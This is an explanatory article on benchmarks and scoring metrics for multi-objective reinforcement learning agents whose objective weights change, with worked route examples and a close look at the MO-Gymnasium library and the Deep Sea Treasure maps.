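# Benchmarks for testing reinforcement learning agents when the weights on their objectives change

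## What it means to change the weights, and how the result is scored

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward from its environment, and over many attempts learns to choose actions that earn more reward. A single reward is enough when a task has one objective, but many practical tasks have several that conflict. A delivery van, for example, can reach its customers sooner only by burning more fuel. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate reward for each objective, here time and fuel, and a list of weights specifies how much each one counts.

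*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem of changing weights with the example of fuel prices. If the price of fuel goes up, a quicker trip may no longer be worth the extra fuel. An agent that learned to drive a van at the old price would then burn too much fuel to save time. The benchmarks in this field are simulated tasks and games in which researchers deliberately change the weights and measure how much performance the agent loses as a result.

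An agent is robust to a change of weights if its utility stays near the best attainable under the new weights, which often requires it to behave differently. For example, a van that drives exactly as before after the price of fuel doubles may be wasting a lot of money.

### The decision problem

The formal setting is the multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP. The version that de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, set out has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. Only the reward function differs from the ordinary case, because it returns a vector $\mathbf{r}$ with one entry per objective.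 A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the odds of each action. Its expected return is a vector too:

$$\mathbf{v}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{r}_t\Big]$$

A weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ has one non-negative number per objective, and the numbers sum to 1. Some papers call it the preference. Nearly everything below assumes linear utility, which is the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi}$, although people's priorities can be non-linear.

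Suppose the van has three routes, each with a score from 0 to 10 for speed and another for fuel saved. The motorway scores (10, 2), the back roads (2, 10) and the ring road (7, 7). If speed has weight $w$ and fuel has weight $1-w$, the utilities are $2+8w$ for the motorway, $10-8w$ for the back roads and 7 for the ring road. The motorway is best when $w$ is above 5/8, the back roads are best when it is below 3/8, and the ring road is best in between. Each of these three intervals is a weight region, a set of weight vectors that share the same optimal policy. The van should change route only when a change of weights crosses from one region into another.

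Now add a route D that returns (8, 5). No other route matches it on both scores and beats it on one, so D belongs to the Pareto front, the return vectors that no other policy dominates in this way. Yet no weights make D the best choice. Its utility is $5+3w$, which is below 7 until $w$ reaches 2/3, and by then the motorway is already ahead. A driver who took A one morning in three and C on the other two would average (8, 5⅓), which beats D outright. (So D is on the front only as long as the van has to stick to one route.)

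A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every weight vector under linear utility. For the van, this set is A, B and C, without D. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, make the same point with a guinea pig in a maze. Four corners of the maze hold hay and carrot in the amounts (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). The guinea pig should go to the pure hay if its weight on hay is above 0.6, to the pure carrot if it is below 0.4, and to the even mixture if it is in between. The fourth corner is never the best choice under linear utility.

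According to *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the full Pareto set contains the best policy for any utility that rises with every objective, including non-linear ones, but it can be too large to learn or search. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) adds that the Pareto front often holds infinitely many policies, especially when agents may randomize, while a convex coverage set can be much smaller. The van, for example, can reach every point on the line between A and C by mixing the two routes in different proportions, but for any given weights one of the pure routes does at least as well as the mixture, so a convex coverage set can leave the mixtures out.

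With three objectives, the weight regions are parts of a triangle. Barrett and Narayanan map them for a small grid world where an agent can collect two resources and risks attack on two enemy squares. Six policies are optimal somewhere in the triangle. One goes straight to the second resource and avoids both enemies, another collects both resources and walks through both enemy squares, and the rest fall between these in risk and reward.

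An agent can hold its coverage set as separate policies and switch between them, or it can use a weight-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes the current weight vector as an input along with the state. De las Heras Molins and colleagues argue for the single policy because optimal policies for similar weights often share much of their structure, so training them separately means learning the same behavior twice. Researchers usually draw a new weight vector for each training episode (one run of the task from start to finish). The network may still learn to drive well while its actions depend little on the weight input, which matters a good deal for scoring.

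The effect of a weight also depends on the units of the objectives. If the van's fuel savings are scored from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the routes return (10, 20), (2, 100) and (7, 70). The roads are the same, but the motorway is now best only when the weight on speed is above about 0.94, which is about 6% of all weights, down from three eighths. When a benchmark draws weights uniformly, the reward scales therefore affect how much each policy counts, and whoever set those scales may not have noticed.

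### Where the problem comes from

Abels and colleagues credit the problem of changing weights to Natarajan and Tadepalli's *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (2005). Its idea is that a small number of optimal policies may cover the infinitely many weight vectors well, so an agent that keeps the policies it has learned should seldom have to learn from scratch.

The method works as follows. The agent learns a policy for the current weights. When the weights change to $\mathbf{w}'$, it puts that policy in a store $\Pi$ together with the policy's return vector. It then scores every stored policy under the new weights and starts from the best one:

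$$\pi_{\text{init}} = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \mathbf{v}^{\pi}\cdot\mathbf{w}'$$

The agent then keeps learning from that starting point. It stores vectors because it can re-score them under any weights without more driving, whereas a single utility figure would be out of date as soon as the weights changed. If the van has stored A and B and the weight on speed changes to 0.55, A scores 6.4 and B scores 5.6. The van therefore starts from A, the motorway, and further learning may lead it to the ring road, which scores 7.

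To avoid storing near-duplicates, the agent in Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues' *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* keeps a newly learned policy only if it improves on its starting point, under the new weights, by more than a set threshold. They also found that in a simplified strategy game, where a peasant gathers wood and gold and fights off an enemy, an agent without a task hierarchy learned more slowly from a single stored policy than from scratch. Its results improved as it encountered more weight vectors. Their 2008 journal version, which has the same title, reports significant transfer both with and without the hierarchy, so reuse seems to hurt mainly early on, when the store is nearly empty.

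Natarajan and Tadepalli tested the method on two problems, network routing and a version of Buridan's ass, in which a hungry donkey stands between two portions of food. In the version common in reinforcement learning, the portion the donkey walks away from may be stolen, so eating one conflicts with guarding the other. Network routing means choosing paths for traffic through a network. In both problems, a small number of stored policies covered the weights well. This is decent evidence for the idea, though the problems are modest. Abels and colleagues regard the donkey problem, with its few discrete states, as unrepresentative of real tasks, where the states may be camera images and too numerous for a table of values.

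Barrett and Narayanan instead had the agent learn everything in advance. Ordinary value iteration keeps, for each state and action, the highest expected return. Their algorithm keeps all the return vectors that are best for some weights, which form the corners of a convex hull. Once it has finished, the user can change the weights and the agent has nothing left to learn. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of objectives in the worst case. Abels and colleagues object that when weights change during learning, there is often no time to learn a whole coverage set first, and that training for weights that may never be used takes time away from the current ones. Which approach looks better depends on whether the test counts the losses an agent incurs while it is still learning.

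### Four kinds of test

In the oldest kind of test, the agent trains without knowing the weights, which are given afterwards. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) divides this case into three phases. The agent computes a set of policies in the learning phase, the user's priorities become known and determine which policy is chosen in the selection phase, and the agent runs that policy in the execution phase. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) separates this from two neighboring cases. If the utility function is known before training, ordinary single-objective learning is in principle enough. If nobody can ever write the function down, a person has to choose a policy from the set. Tests that give the weights after training score only the final quality, with no limit on how long the agent takes to reach it.

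The weights can also change abruptly while the agent is learning. Abels and colleagues held one weight vector for thousands of steps, then drew a new one at random from all possible vectors, and added up the agent's losses along the way. An agent that spends a long time on one weight vector may forget what it learned for others. It can overfit to the current vector, and its memory of past experience fills up with episodes that suit only that vector.

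In their second scenario, the weights drifted during learning, moving in a straight line toward a random target over ten episodes and then toward another. No weight vector lasts long enough for the agent to finish learning its policy, so the risk is that it settles on a policy that is decent for most weights but optimal for none. An agent could handle jumps well and drift badly, or the reverse, which is a reason to report the two results separately.

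Finally, the weights may change within an episode, when the van is already on the road. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested this by switching the weights halfway through a game of Tetris. Since training usually fixes one weight vector per episode, a switch midway can leave the agent in a state that its new weights would never have led it to. It also makes the best attainable utility harder to define. If saving fuel becomes more important when the van is ten miles along the motorway, the van should be compared with the best it can do from there, rather than with a route that took the back roads from the depot.

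The new weights can come from a network instead of a user. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that uses a second network to set the weights while it operates. The designers first train a weight-conditioned policy and freeze it. They then train the second network, which takes in the robot's state and the previous weights and outputs new weights less often than the robot chooses its movements. A penalty on the squared difference between successive weight vectors discourages abrupt switching, and the penalty relaxes when the command or the robot's posture changes quickly. *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* treats the changing weights as part of the state, so an agent trained that way could in principle prepare for a change before it happens.

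Each of the four kinds of test is easier when the agent is told the weights and harder when it must infer them. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2023) starts from the observation that a decision-maker's priorities are often unavailable, while their behavior can be observed. Barrett and Narayanan had already sketched a method for inferring weights from behavior, which assumes that the person acts optimally, finds all the weights under which each observed action would be best, and keeps those that fit every action. Under that assumption, a driver who takes the ring road must put a weight between 3/8 and 5/8 on speed. In *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), the weights are hidden and drift with context, and the agent keeps a probability distribution over them that it updates from recent experience.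 A poor result in such a test is harder to interpret, because the agent may have guessed the weights wrongly, or guessed them correctly and then acted badly.

### The scores

Regret is the most direct measure. For an episode with discounted return $\mathbf{g}$ under weights $\mathbf{w}$, Abels and colleagues define it as

$$\text{regret} = \max_{\pi}\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi}\big) - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

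where the first term is the utility of the optimal policy for those weights and the second is the utility that the agent obtained. Raw utility is hard to compare across weights, since the best possible figure for the van is 10 when only speed counts and 7 when both objectives count equally. The regret of an optimal policy is zero either way. (In an environment with chance in it, a lucky episode can even come out below zero, so the average is what counts.) The drawback is that somebody has to know the optimum. That is easy for three routes, and for a complicated simulation it may be impossible.

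Where the optimum is unknown, researchers usually score the set of solutions that the agent has found. Let $F$ be the agent's non-dominated return vectors. Hypervolume is the volume of objective space between a reference point $\mathbf{z}$ and those vectors:

$$\mathrm{HV}(F;\mathbf{z}) = \mathrm{Vol}\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v}\in F}[\mathbf{z},\mathbf{v}]\Big)$$

Each $[\mathbf{z},\mathbf{v}]$ is a box with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at a solution. With a reference point of (0, 0), the boxes for the van's three routes overlap, so the area they cover together is easiest to find by adding vertical strips, which gives 2 × 10 + 5 × 7 + 3 × 2 = 61.

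De las Heras Molins and colleagues review the standard scores and their weaknesses. They note that under hypervolume, unlike many other scores, a set that completely dominates another always scores higher. They also warn that the reference point can have a large influence, as it does in the van example. Measured from (0, 0), route C alone covers 49 and routes A and B together cover 36, so C scores higher. Measured from (−10, −10), C alone covers 289 and the pair covers 336, so the pair scores higher. Hypervolume can also rise when a set gains solutions that linear weights never select. Adding route D raises the total from 61 to 64 but doesn't benefit any user with linear utility.

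Sparsity measures the gaps between solutions. Sort the values of each objective $d$ separately, square the differences between neighbors, add them up over all $D$ objectives, and divide by the number of solutions less one:

$$\mathrm{SP}(F) = \frac{1}{|F|-1}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{i=1}^{|F|-1}\big(F^{d}_{i}-F^{d}_{i+1}\big)^{2}$$

Lower sparsity is supposed to be better, because a dense set gives the user finer choices. For the van, the sorted values are 2, 7 and 10 on both objectives, so the squared gaps are 25 and 9 on each, and the sparsity is 68/2 = 34. If the fuel scores are put on the scale from 0 to 100, the sparsity becomes 1,717. A set can also be dense because all its solutions are close together in one corner, so low sparsity alone is weak evidence that a set is good.

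Expected utility brings the weights in. It is the average, over weight vectors, of the utility of the best solution in the agent's set:

$$\mathrm{EU}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v}\in F}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\Big]$$

With uniform weights, the van's expected utility is the area under the highest of its three utility lines:

$$\int_{0}^{3/8}(10-8w)\,dw+\int_{3/8}^{5/8}7\,dw+\int_{5/8}^{1}(2+8w)\,dw = 3.1875+1.75+3.1875 = 8.125$$

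The trouble is in the maximum. As de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out, the formula assumes that the agent runs the best policy it has for the weights it is given, and a weight-conditioned network offers no such guarantee. Realized utility removes the assumption. If $\mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the return that the agent obtains when given $\mathbf{w}$, then

$$\mathrm{RU} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}\big]$$

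A van could learn all three routes but have A and B the wrong way round, so that it drives the back roads when speed matters and the motorway when fuel matters. It has the same set of solutions as a van that chooses correctly, so its hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility are identical. Its realized utility is 1.3125 + 1.75 + 1.3125 = 4.375. A third van, which has learned only the ring road and ignores the weights, has a realized utility of 7.

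| Agent | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Sparsity | Expected utility | Realized utility | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes, chosen correctly | 61 | 34 | 8.125 | 8.125 | 0 |
| Three routes, A and B swapped | 61 | 34 | 8.125 | 4.375 | 3.75 |
| Always C | 49 | undefined | 7 | 7 | 1.125 |

The swapped van scores higher on both hypervolume and expected utility than the van that always takes the ring road, but its realized utility is lower. Mean regret accounts for this difference because it is the sum of two losses. The first is the best attainable average utility minus the agent's expected utility, and it comes from policies the agent never learned. The second is expected utility minus realized utility, and it comes from running the wrong policy out of those the agent has. The ring-road van's regret of 1.125 is entirely the first kind of loss, and the swapped van's regret of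 3.75 is entirely the second. A paper that reports only hypervolume or expected utility leaves out the second loss, which is a serious omission for an agent that has to follow changing weights.

Realized utility also has a limitation: the ring-road van scores a fairly good 7 without responding to the weights at all. Controllability is the degree to which changing the weights changes the agent's returns in the intended direction. De las Heras Molins and colleagues measure it by the rank correlation between each weight and the return on the matching objective.

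### When a benchmark tests a change of weights

These scores are informative only in environments where the optimal policy changes with the weights. If the ring road returned (10, 10), it would be the best route under every weight vector. A van that always took it would have zero regret however much the weights changed, even if it never received them as input.

The test weights also have to cross a border between regions. With the original three routes, a benchmark that varied the weight on speed only between 0.4 and 0.6 would stay in route C's region, so the van that always takes the ring road would get a perfect score.

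Even when both conditions hold, an agent may gain little from following the weights. The useful comparison is with the best single policy, the route an agent would choose if it had to use one route for all weights. For the van this is C, which achieves 7 out of a possible 8.125. Following the weights can therefore add at most 1.125, or about 14 percent of the optimum. If an agent's results vary by more than that between training runs, a handful of runs will not show whether it follows the weights or has merely found a good compromise.

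## MO-Gymnasium, the shared library of environments

MO-Gymnasium is an open-source Python library of more than 20 environments in which every reward is a vector. Researchers had published many such environments before, but often as code for a single paper, which they then stopped maintaining. An earlier shared collection, MORL-Glue (2017), was never widely adopted. In *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Felten, Alegre and colleagues attribute this to its use of Java and its focus on problems small enough to solve with a table of values, when the field had moved to Python and neural networks.

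Alegre, Felten and colleagues first presented the library in 2022 as MO-Gym. It became MO-Gymnasium in January 2023, when it joined the Farama Foundation, which now maintains both it and Gymnasium, the standard library for single-objective reinforcement learning. The first stable version came out in June 2023. The latest version listed in the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2024) is 1.3.1, from October 2024.

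### What the agent gets back at each step

At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns a new observation, a reward, two flags that show whether the episode is over, and some extra information. The reward in MO-Gymnasium is a vector instead of the single number used in Gymnasium. In Minecart, a cart digs up two kinds of ore and burns fuel. Accelerating away from its base returns (0, 0, −0.03). The first two values are zero because the cart earns nothing for ore until it returns to base, and the third is the penalty for fuel.

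The ordinary version of a task often has weights built into it. Gymnasium's running cheetah, for instance, subtracts an energy cost from a speed reward before the agent receives the result, so nobody can change the weights without changing the task. MO-Gymnasium's environments have no predefined weights. A user who wants a single reward can add LinearReward, a wrapper (a layer of code around the environment) that multiplies the reward vector by a weight vector. The example on the Farama Foundation's home page for the library uses weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. This doesn't affect which policy is best, but it makes every utility and regret 20% larger than if the weights were scaled to sum to 1.

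### The environments

The table below follows the Farama Foundation's documentation and Felten and colleagues' reward definitions. "Known front" means the release notes list a function that returns the true Pareto front.

| Environment | Objectives | What they are | Actions | Known front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | Treasure, time | Discrete | Yes |
| Resource Gathering | 3 | Avoiding death, gold, gem | Discrete | Yes |
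| Fruit Tree | 6 | Six nutrients | Discrete | Yes |
| Minecart | 3 | Two ores, fuel | Discrete | Yes |
| Four-Room | 3 | Three kinds of item | Discrete | None listed |
| Breakable Bottles | 3 | Time, bottles delivered, bottles dropped | Discrete | None listed |
| Fishwood | 2 | Fish, wood | Discrete | None listed |
| Mountain Car | 3 | Time, reversing, driving forward | Discrete | None listed |
| Continuous Mountain Car | 2 | Time, fuel | Continuous | None listed |
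| Lunar Lander | 4 | Landing, progress toward landing, fuel for main and side engines | Either | None listed |
| Water Reservoir | 2 (up to 4) | Flooding, unmet demand for water | Continuous | None listed |
| Highway | 3 | Speed, keeping right, collisions | Discrete | None listed |
| Super Mario | 5 | Distance, time, death, coins, enemies | Discrete | None listed |
| Reacher | 4 | Closeness to four targets | Discrete | None listed |
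| Hopper | 3 (or 2) | Forward speed, height, energy | Continuous | None listed |
| Half-Cheetah, Walker2D, Humanoid, Swimmer | 2 | Forward speed, energy | Continuous | None listed |
| Ant | 3 (or 2) | Speed in two directions, energy | Continuous | None listed |

Researchers measuring regret can look up the optimum for the first four environments. For the others, they have to work it out or use the best result any agent has found so far. If they use the best result so far, an agent can appear to have no regret just because no other agent has done better.

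Some of these environments hardly test a change of weights at all. In Fishwood, a fisherman chooses at each step between the woods, where he collects a piece of wood 90% of the time, and the river, where he catches a fish 10% of the time. Under linear utility, fishing is better only if fish has more than 90% of the weight. With weights drawn uniformly, an agent that always collects wood averages a utility of 0.45 per step, against 0.455 for an agent that follows the weights perfectly. That difference of about 1% would be easy to lose in the noise. (Fishwood's designers were interested in a different problem, utility functions that are non-linear and apply to each episode's outcome, so this isn't a fault in their work.)

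### How MORL-Baselines scores an agent

Felten and colleagues released a companion library, MORL-Baselines, with more than ten learning algorithms that work with MO-Gymnasium's interface. It also contains code for scoring them. The developers describe the scoring protocol in the library's *Performance assessments*, which they still label a work in progress.

Each algorithm is trained ten times per environment, with a different random seed each time. To evaluate a policy, the code runs it for several episodes (five by default, according to MORL-Baselines' *Evaluations*) and averages the returns into one vector. A weight-conditioned policy needs a separate evaluation for each weight vector it receives. The example command for Minecart in MORL-Baselines' *Hyperparameter optimization* sets the number of these vectors to 100. The non-dominated returns make up the agent's estimated front.

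The code then generates test weights, 50 by default, at equal distances over all possible weight vectors. It uses them to compute the expected utility of the estimated front, and it computes the hypervolume from a reference point that the researcher supplies. If a reference front is available, it adds two more scores. Inverted generational distance measures how far the points of the reference front $Z$ lie from the nearest points that the agent found. Maximum utility loss is the largest gap in utility under any weights:

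$$\mathrm{MUL}(F,Z)=\max_{\mathbf{w}}\Big(\max_{\mathbf{v}^*\in Z}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^*-\max_{\mathbf{v}\in F}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\Big)$$

For the delivery van agent that has learned only the ring road, the maximum utility loss is 3. This happens when all the weight is on speed or all of it is on fuel, because the best route then scores 10 and the ring road scores 7. An average hides these cases, which matter to users with extreme priorities.

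Like expected utility, this score gives a perfect result to the van that confuses the motorway with the back roads. The function that logs these scores receives only a list of return vectors, without the weights that produced each one. The standard log leaves out realized utility, but this would be easy to add by averaging the utility that the function for evaluating a single policy already returns for each set of test weights.

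Fifty test weights are enough for two objectives, where neighboring vectors differ by only about 0.02, but very few for the six objectives of Fruit Tree. Even a grid with steps of one third in each weight would need 56 points. An agent could lack the right policy for many small regions of weights without lowering its score, because no test weight falls inside them.

### The results of 2023

Felten and colleagues used about three months of computing time to run their algorithms on the library's environments. In the two Deep Sea Treasure maps and Fruit Tree, which are small and have no randomness, Pareto Q-learning found the whole true front, with a maximum utility loss of 0. This algorithm stores a set of non-dominated return vectors for each state and action. Since an older method without a neural network can solve these environments, a new agent should get close to zero loss on them too.

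On Minecart, GPI-PD scored best on every measure for a given number of training steps. It learns a model of the environment and uses it, along with its existing policies, to select what to train on next. Pareto Conditioned Networks, which take a desired return as input instead of objective weights, scored worse for the same number of steps. But the method runs fast, and Felten and colleagues could not distinguish the two methods when they plotted scores against training time.

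On Half-Cheetah, GPI-PD and its simpler relative GPI-LS had higher hypervolume and expected utility than PGMORL and CAPQL, which had better sparsity. The developers of MORL-Baselines have since marked sparsity "Do not use". The plotted fronts came from 5 million training steps for PGMORL, 200,000 for CAPQL and GPI-LS, and 100,000 for GPI-PD.

These rankings are weak evidence about the algorithms. Felten and colleagues write in their appendix that they did too few runs for valid statistical claims and did not tune every algorithm, and that nobody should treat the results as evidence of differences in performance. This seems somewhat at odds with their main text, where they describe GPI-PD as significantly better than the rest on Minecart. The results are also of little use for judging how agents handle changing weights, because the protocol scores the set of policies an agent has found and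 does not count any losses while the agent adapts.

### What the library fixes

Each environment's name ends in a version number, which the maintainers raise whenever a change might affect results. For example, the Farama Foundation's *MO-Humanoid* page shows that the scale of the energy cost changed between versions 4 and 5, so the same weight vector describes a different trade-off in each. If a paper only mentions "Humanoid", readers can't tell which version it used. Different libraries can also use the same environment names. MO-Playground, a separate library that runs on graphics processors, has its own cheetah, hopper, walker, ant and humanoid, according to its *Overview*, and scores on those may not be comparable with scores on MO-Gymnasium's.

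The version of the library also matters, because the maintainers have fixed errors that a reader could not detect from an environment's name alone. The Farama Foundation's release notes for February 2023 report a fix to the evaluation function, which had been passing the agent an empty value instead of each weight vector, so a test of a weight-conditioned policy with that function would have been meaningless. In August 2023 the maintainers corrected the computation of the known front for the deterministic version of Minecart, and in October 2024 they fixed an off-by-one error in the discounted returns.

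### What each researcher still chooses

Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025) used the library in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their method relabels an agent's stored experience with other weights, so that the agent can learn about several weight vectors from the same step. They tested it on six of the simulated robots, with 300,000 training steps and five seeds, half the number of seeds in the MORL-Baselines protocol. Every 10,000 steps, they scored the agent on a fixed grid of weights.

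Shianifar and colleagues also chose the reference point for hypervolume, (−100, −100) for all six robots. A Swimmer robot that did nothing would return about (0, 0), since it would neither move forward nor spend energy, so its hypervolume would be about 100 × 100 = 10,000. The paper's two agents averaged about 5,400 and 10,400. The motionless robot would beat one agent and nearly match the other on hypervolume, even though its expected utility would be about zero and both agents had an expected utility of about 22. Shianifar and colleagues sensibly treat Swimmer as a draw, but the library includes no warning about this effect of the reference point.

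Researchers must also choose how to distribute the test weights, and a uniform grid may not be a good default. According to the Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D* page, weights of 1 for speed and 0.001 for energy recover the original single-objective task. On a uniform grid of 50 weight vectors, only the one with all its weight on speed comes close to that trade-off. The other 49 give energy far more weight relative to speed than the original task did. A researcher can rescale an objective with one of the library's wrappers, but this also changes which policy each weight vector selects.

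Not all research on changing weights uses MO-Gymnasium. De las Heras Molins and colleagues switched the weights mid-episode in Tetris, which the library doesn't include. MORL-Generalization, a 2025 benchmark, varies the environment as well as the weights.

### The library has no schedule of weight changes

MO-Gymnasium supplies the reward vector, and the user chooses the weights. Its LinearReward wrapper takes a single weight vector, and the other wrappers in the documentation normalize or clip rewards, skip frames, or record statistics. The functions in MORL-Baselines' *Weights helpers* generate only equally spaced vectors, random vectors, or vectors with all the weight on one objective. None of these functions determines when the weights should change, how far they should move, or how long the agent has to adapt.

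Adding a schedule takes little work. A researcher can leave out the wrapper, choose the weights $\mathbf{w}_t$ for each step, pass them to the agent, and compute $\mathbf{w}_t\cdot\mathbf{r}_t$ from the reward vector that the environment returns. But two researchers who do this separately may well choose different schedules, and then their results will not be comparable even if they use the same environment. Minecart, for example, comes from Abels and colleagues, who tested their agent with both sudden jumps and gradual drift in the weights. The library includes the environment but not their schedules.

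The known fronts give the best returns from the start of an episode, so they do not give the optimum when the weights change partway through one.

If a paper reports results on MO-Gymnasium and gives the version, readers can find out which rewards the agent received. Under the standard protocol, the researcher has usually scored a set of finished policies on a fixed set of weights, as in the oldest kind of test, where the user sets priorities after training. Any change of weights the agent experiences comes from code the researcher wrote, so the paper has to describe that code for its score to count as evidence of robustness.

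## Deep Sea Treasure: a map on which the weights may not matter

Deep Sea Treasure is a small grid world in which a submarine looks for treasure on a sloping sea floor. Vamplew and colleagues introduced it in 2011 as one of a set of test problems for multi-objective reinforcement learning, and researchers have used it ever since. It is simple enough that we can work out by hand how often a change of weights should change the agent's behavior, which on the original map is rarely.

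The grid is 10 squares wide and 11 deep. The submarine starts in the top left corner and moves one square up, down, left or right. Each column has one treasure on the sea floor, and the episode ends when the submarine reaches one. The two objectives are treasure and time. Every move gives a time reward of −1. The treasure reward is zero until the submarine reaches a treasure, when it equals that treasure's value. The sea floor gets deeper to the right, and the treasures there are worth more but take longer to reach.

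Deep Sea Treasure is deterministic, so the best way to reach any treasure is the shortest route, whose length is the number of columns to cross plus the number of rows to descend. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the ten treasure values and notes that the shortest routes to them give the exact Pareto front.

### Two useful treasures out of ten

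Suppose treasure has weight $w$ and time has weight $1-w$. Without discounting, a treasure of value $T$ that is $s$ steps away has utility

$$u = wT-(1-w)s$$

The nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes one step, so its utility is $2w-1$. The deepest is worth 124 and takes 19 steps, so its utility is $143w-19$. The two utilities are equal when $141w=18$, or $w \approx 0.13$.

Linear weights can make a treasure between these two the best choice only if it lies above the straight line that joins them on a plot of value against steps. They never select a treasure below the line, just as they never select the van's route D. At $s$ steps, the line's height is $1+\tfrac{123}{18}(s-1)$.

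| Steps | Treasure value | Height of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 16 | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | 83.0 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 |
| 17 | 74 | 110.3 |
| 19 | 124 | 124 |

All eight middle treasures fall well short of being the best choice at any weight. The best choice therefore switches only once, and for about 87% of uniformly drawn weights it is the deepest treasure. Abels and colleagues also count just two policies in the original map's convex coverage set. With the discount factor of 0.95 that they used, the switch moves to a weight of about 0.19, but still only two treasures are ever the best choice.

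An agent that always went to the deepest treasure would have an average utility of 52.5, while one that followed the weights perfectly would average 53.65, so ignoring the weights lowers average utility by only about 2%. An agent that only ever found the nearest treasure would average zero. A score on this map therefore mostly shows whether the agent found the deepest treasure. That is a fair test of exploration, since an untrained agent moving at random will usually reach a shallow treasure first, but it is a very weak test of how well an agent handles changing weights.

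Making the map smaller doesn't remove the problem. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Nguyen, 2018) used a version with three treasures, worth 1, 26.25 and 100, at distances of 3, 5 and 7 steps. A straight line between the nearest and deepest treasures passes through 50.5 at 5 steps, well above 26.25, so the middle treasure is not the best choice under any positive weights. The best choice switches from the nearest treasure to the deepest when the weight on treasure reaches 4/103, so the deepest is best for 96% of weights.

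Hypervolume also changes little when treasures are missing. In the experiments of *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), the new method recovered all ten points of the front, and a baseline named RA found only the two extremes. Their hypervolumes were about 22,845 and 22,437, a difference of less than 2%. (These figures are consistent with a reference point of no treasure and 200 steps, which gives 22,855 for the whole front and 22,462 for the two extremes alone.) RA's two treasures are enough for a user with linear utility, but a user with non-linear utility could do much better with one of the other eight, for example if they need a treasure worth at least 20 and want it quickly.

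### Maps on which more treasures count

Abels and colleagues fixed the problem in their experiments by designing a map where, at a discount factor of 0.95, each treasure is the best choice for about 10% of weights. A large change in the weights then nearly always changes which treasure is best.

MO-Gymnasium instead uses a map whose front bulges above the line between the extremes. Papers usually call this map convex and the original one concave. According to the Farama Foundation's *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page, the convex map is the default and its top value is 23.7. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient* lists all the values, which run from 0.7 to 23.7, and the treasures are the same number of steps away as on the original map.

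To find where the best choice changes, compare each treasure with the next one down. If going deeper adds $\Delta T$ to the value and takes $\Delta s$ more steps, it pays when

$$w > \frac{\Delta s}{\Delta s+\Delta T}$$

The second treasure, for example, is worth 7.5 more than the first but takes two more steps to reach, so it becomes the better choice once the weight on treasure passes 2/9.5, or about 0.211. Without discounting, the intervals are as follows.

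| Treasure value | Steps | Best for treasure weights | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 to 0.211 | 21.1% |
| 8.2 | 3 | 0.211 to 0.377 | 16.7% |
| 11.5 | 5 | 0.377 to 0.444 | 6.7% |
| 14.0 | 7 | 0.444 to 0.476 | 3.2% |
| 15.1 | 8 | 0.476 to 0.500 | 2.4% |
| 16.1 | 9 | 0.500 to 0.533 | 3.3% |
| 19.6 | 13 | 0.533 to 0.588 | 5.5% |
| 20.3 | 14 | 0.588 only, tied | 0% |
| 22.4 | 17 | 0.588 to 0.606 | 1.8% |
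| 23.7 | 19 | 0.606 to 1 | 39.4% |

The treasure worth 20.3 lies exactly on the line between its two neighbors, so it ties with them at one weight and is worse than one of them at every other weight. An agent that never found it would have no regret from missing it. Discounting breaks the tie, but at a discount factor of 0.99 this treasure is best for only about 0.6% of weights.

Adapting to the weights matters much more on this map than on the original. The best possible average utility is 6.72. An agent that chooses the same treasure for all weights can average at most 3.55, which it gets from either the treasure worth 15.1 or the one worth 16.1.

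The middle treasures still add little to the average, though. An agent that knew only the nearest and deepest treasures, and switched between them at the right weight, would average 6.30, or 94% of the optimum. Its worst loss would be 2.50, at a weight of about 0.44, where the best choice is the treasure worth 11.5. Maximum utility loss would therefore reveal the eight missing treasures much more clearly than expected utility would. A researcher who wants the middle treasures to count for more in an average can draw more test weights between 0.35 and 0.65, or use a map like Abels and colleagues'.

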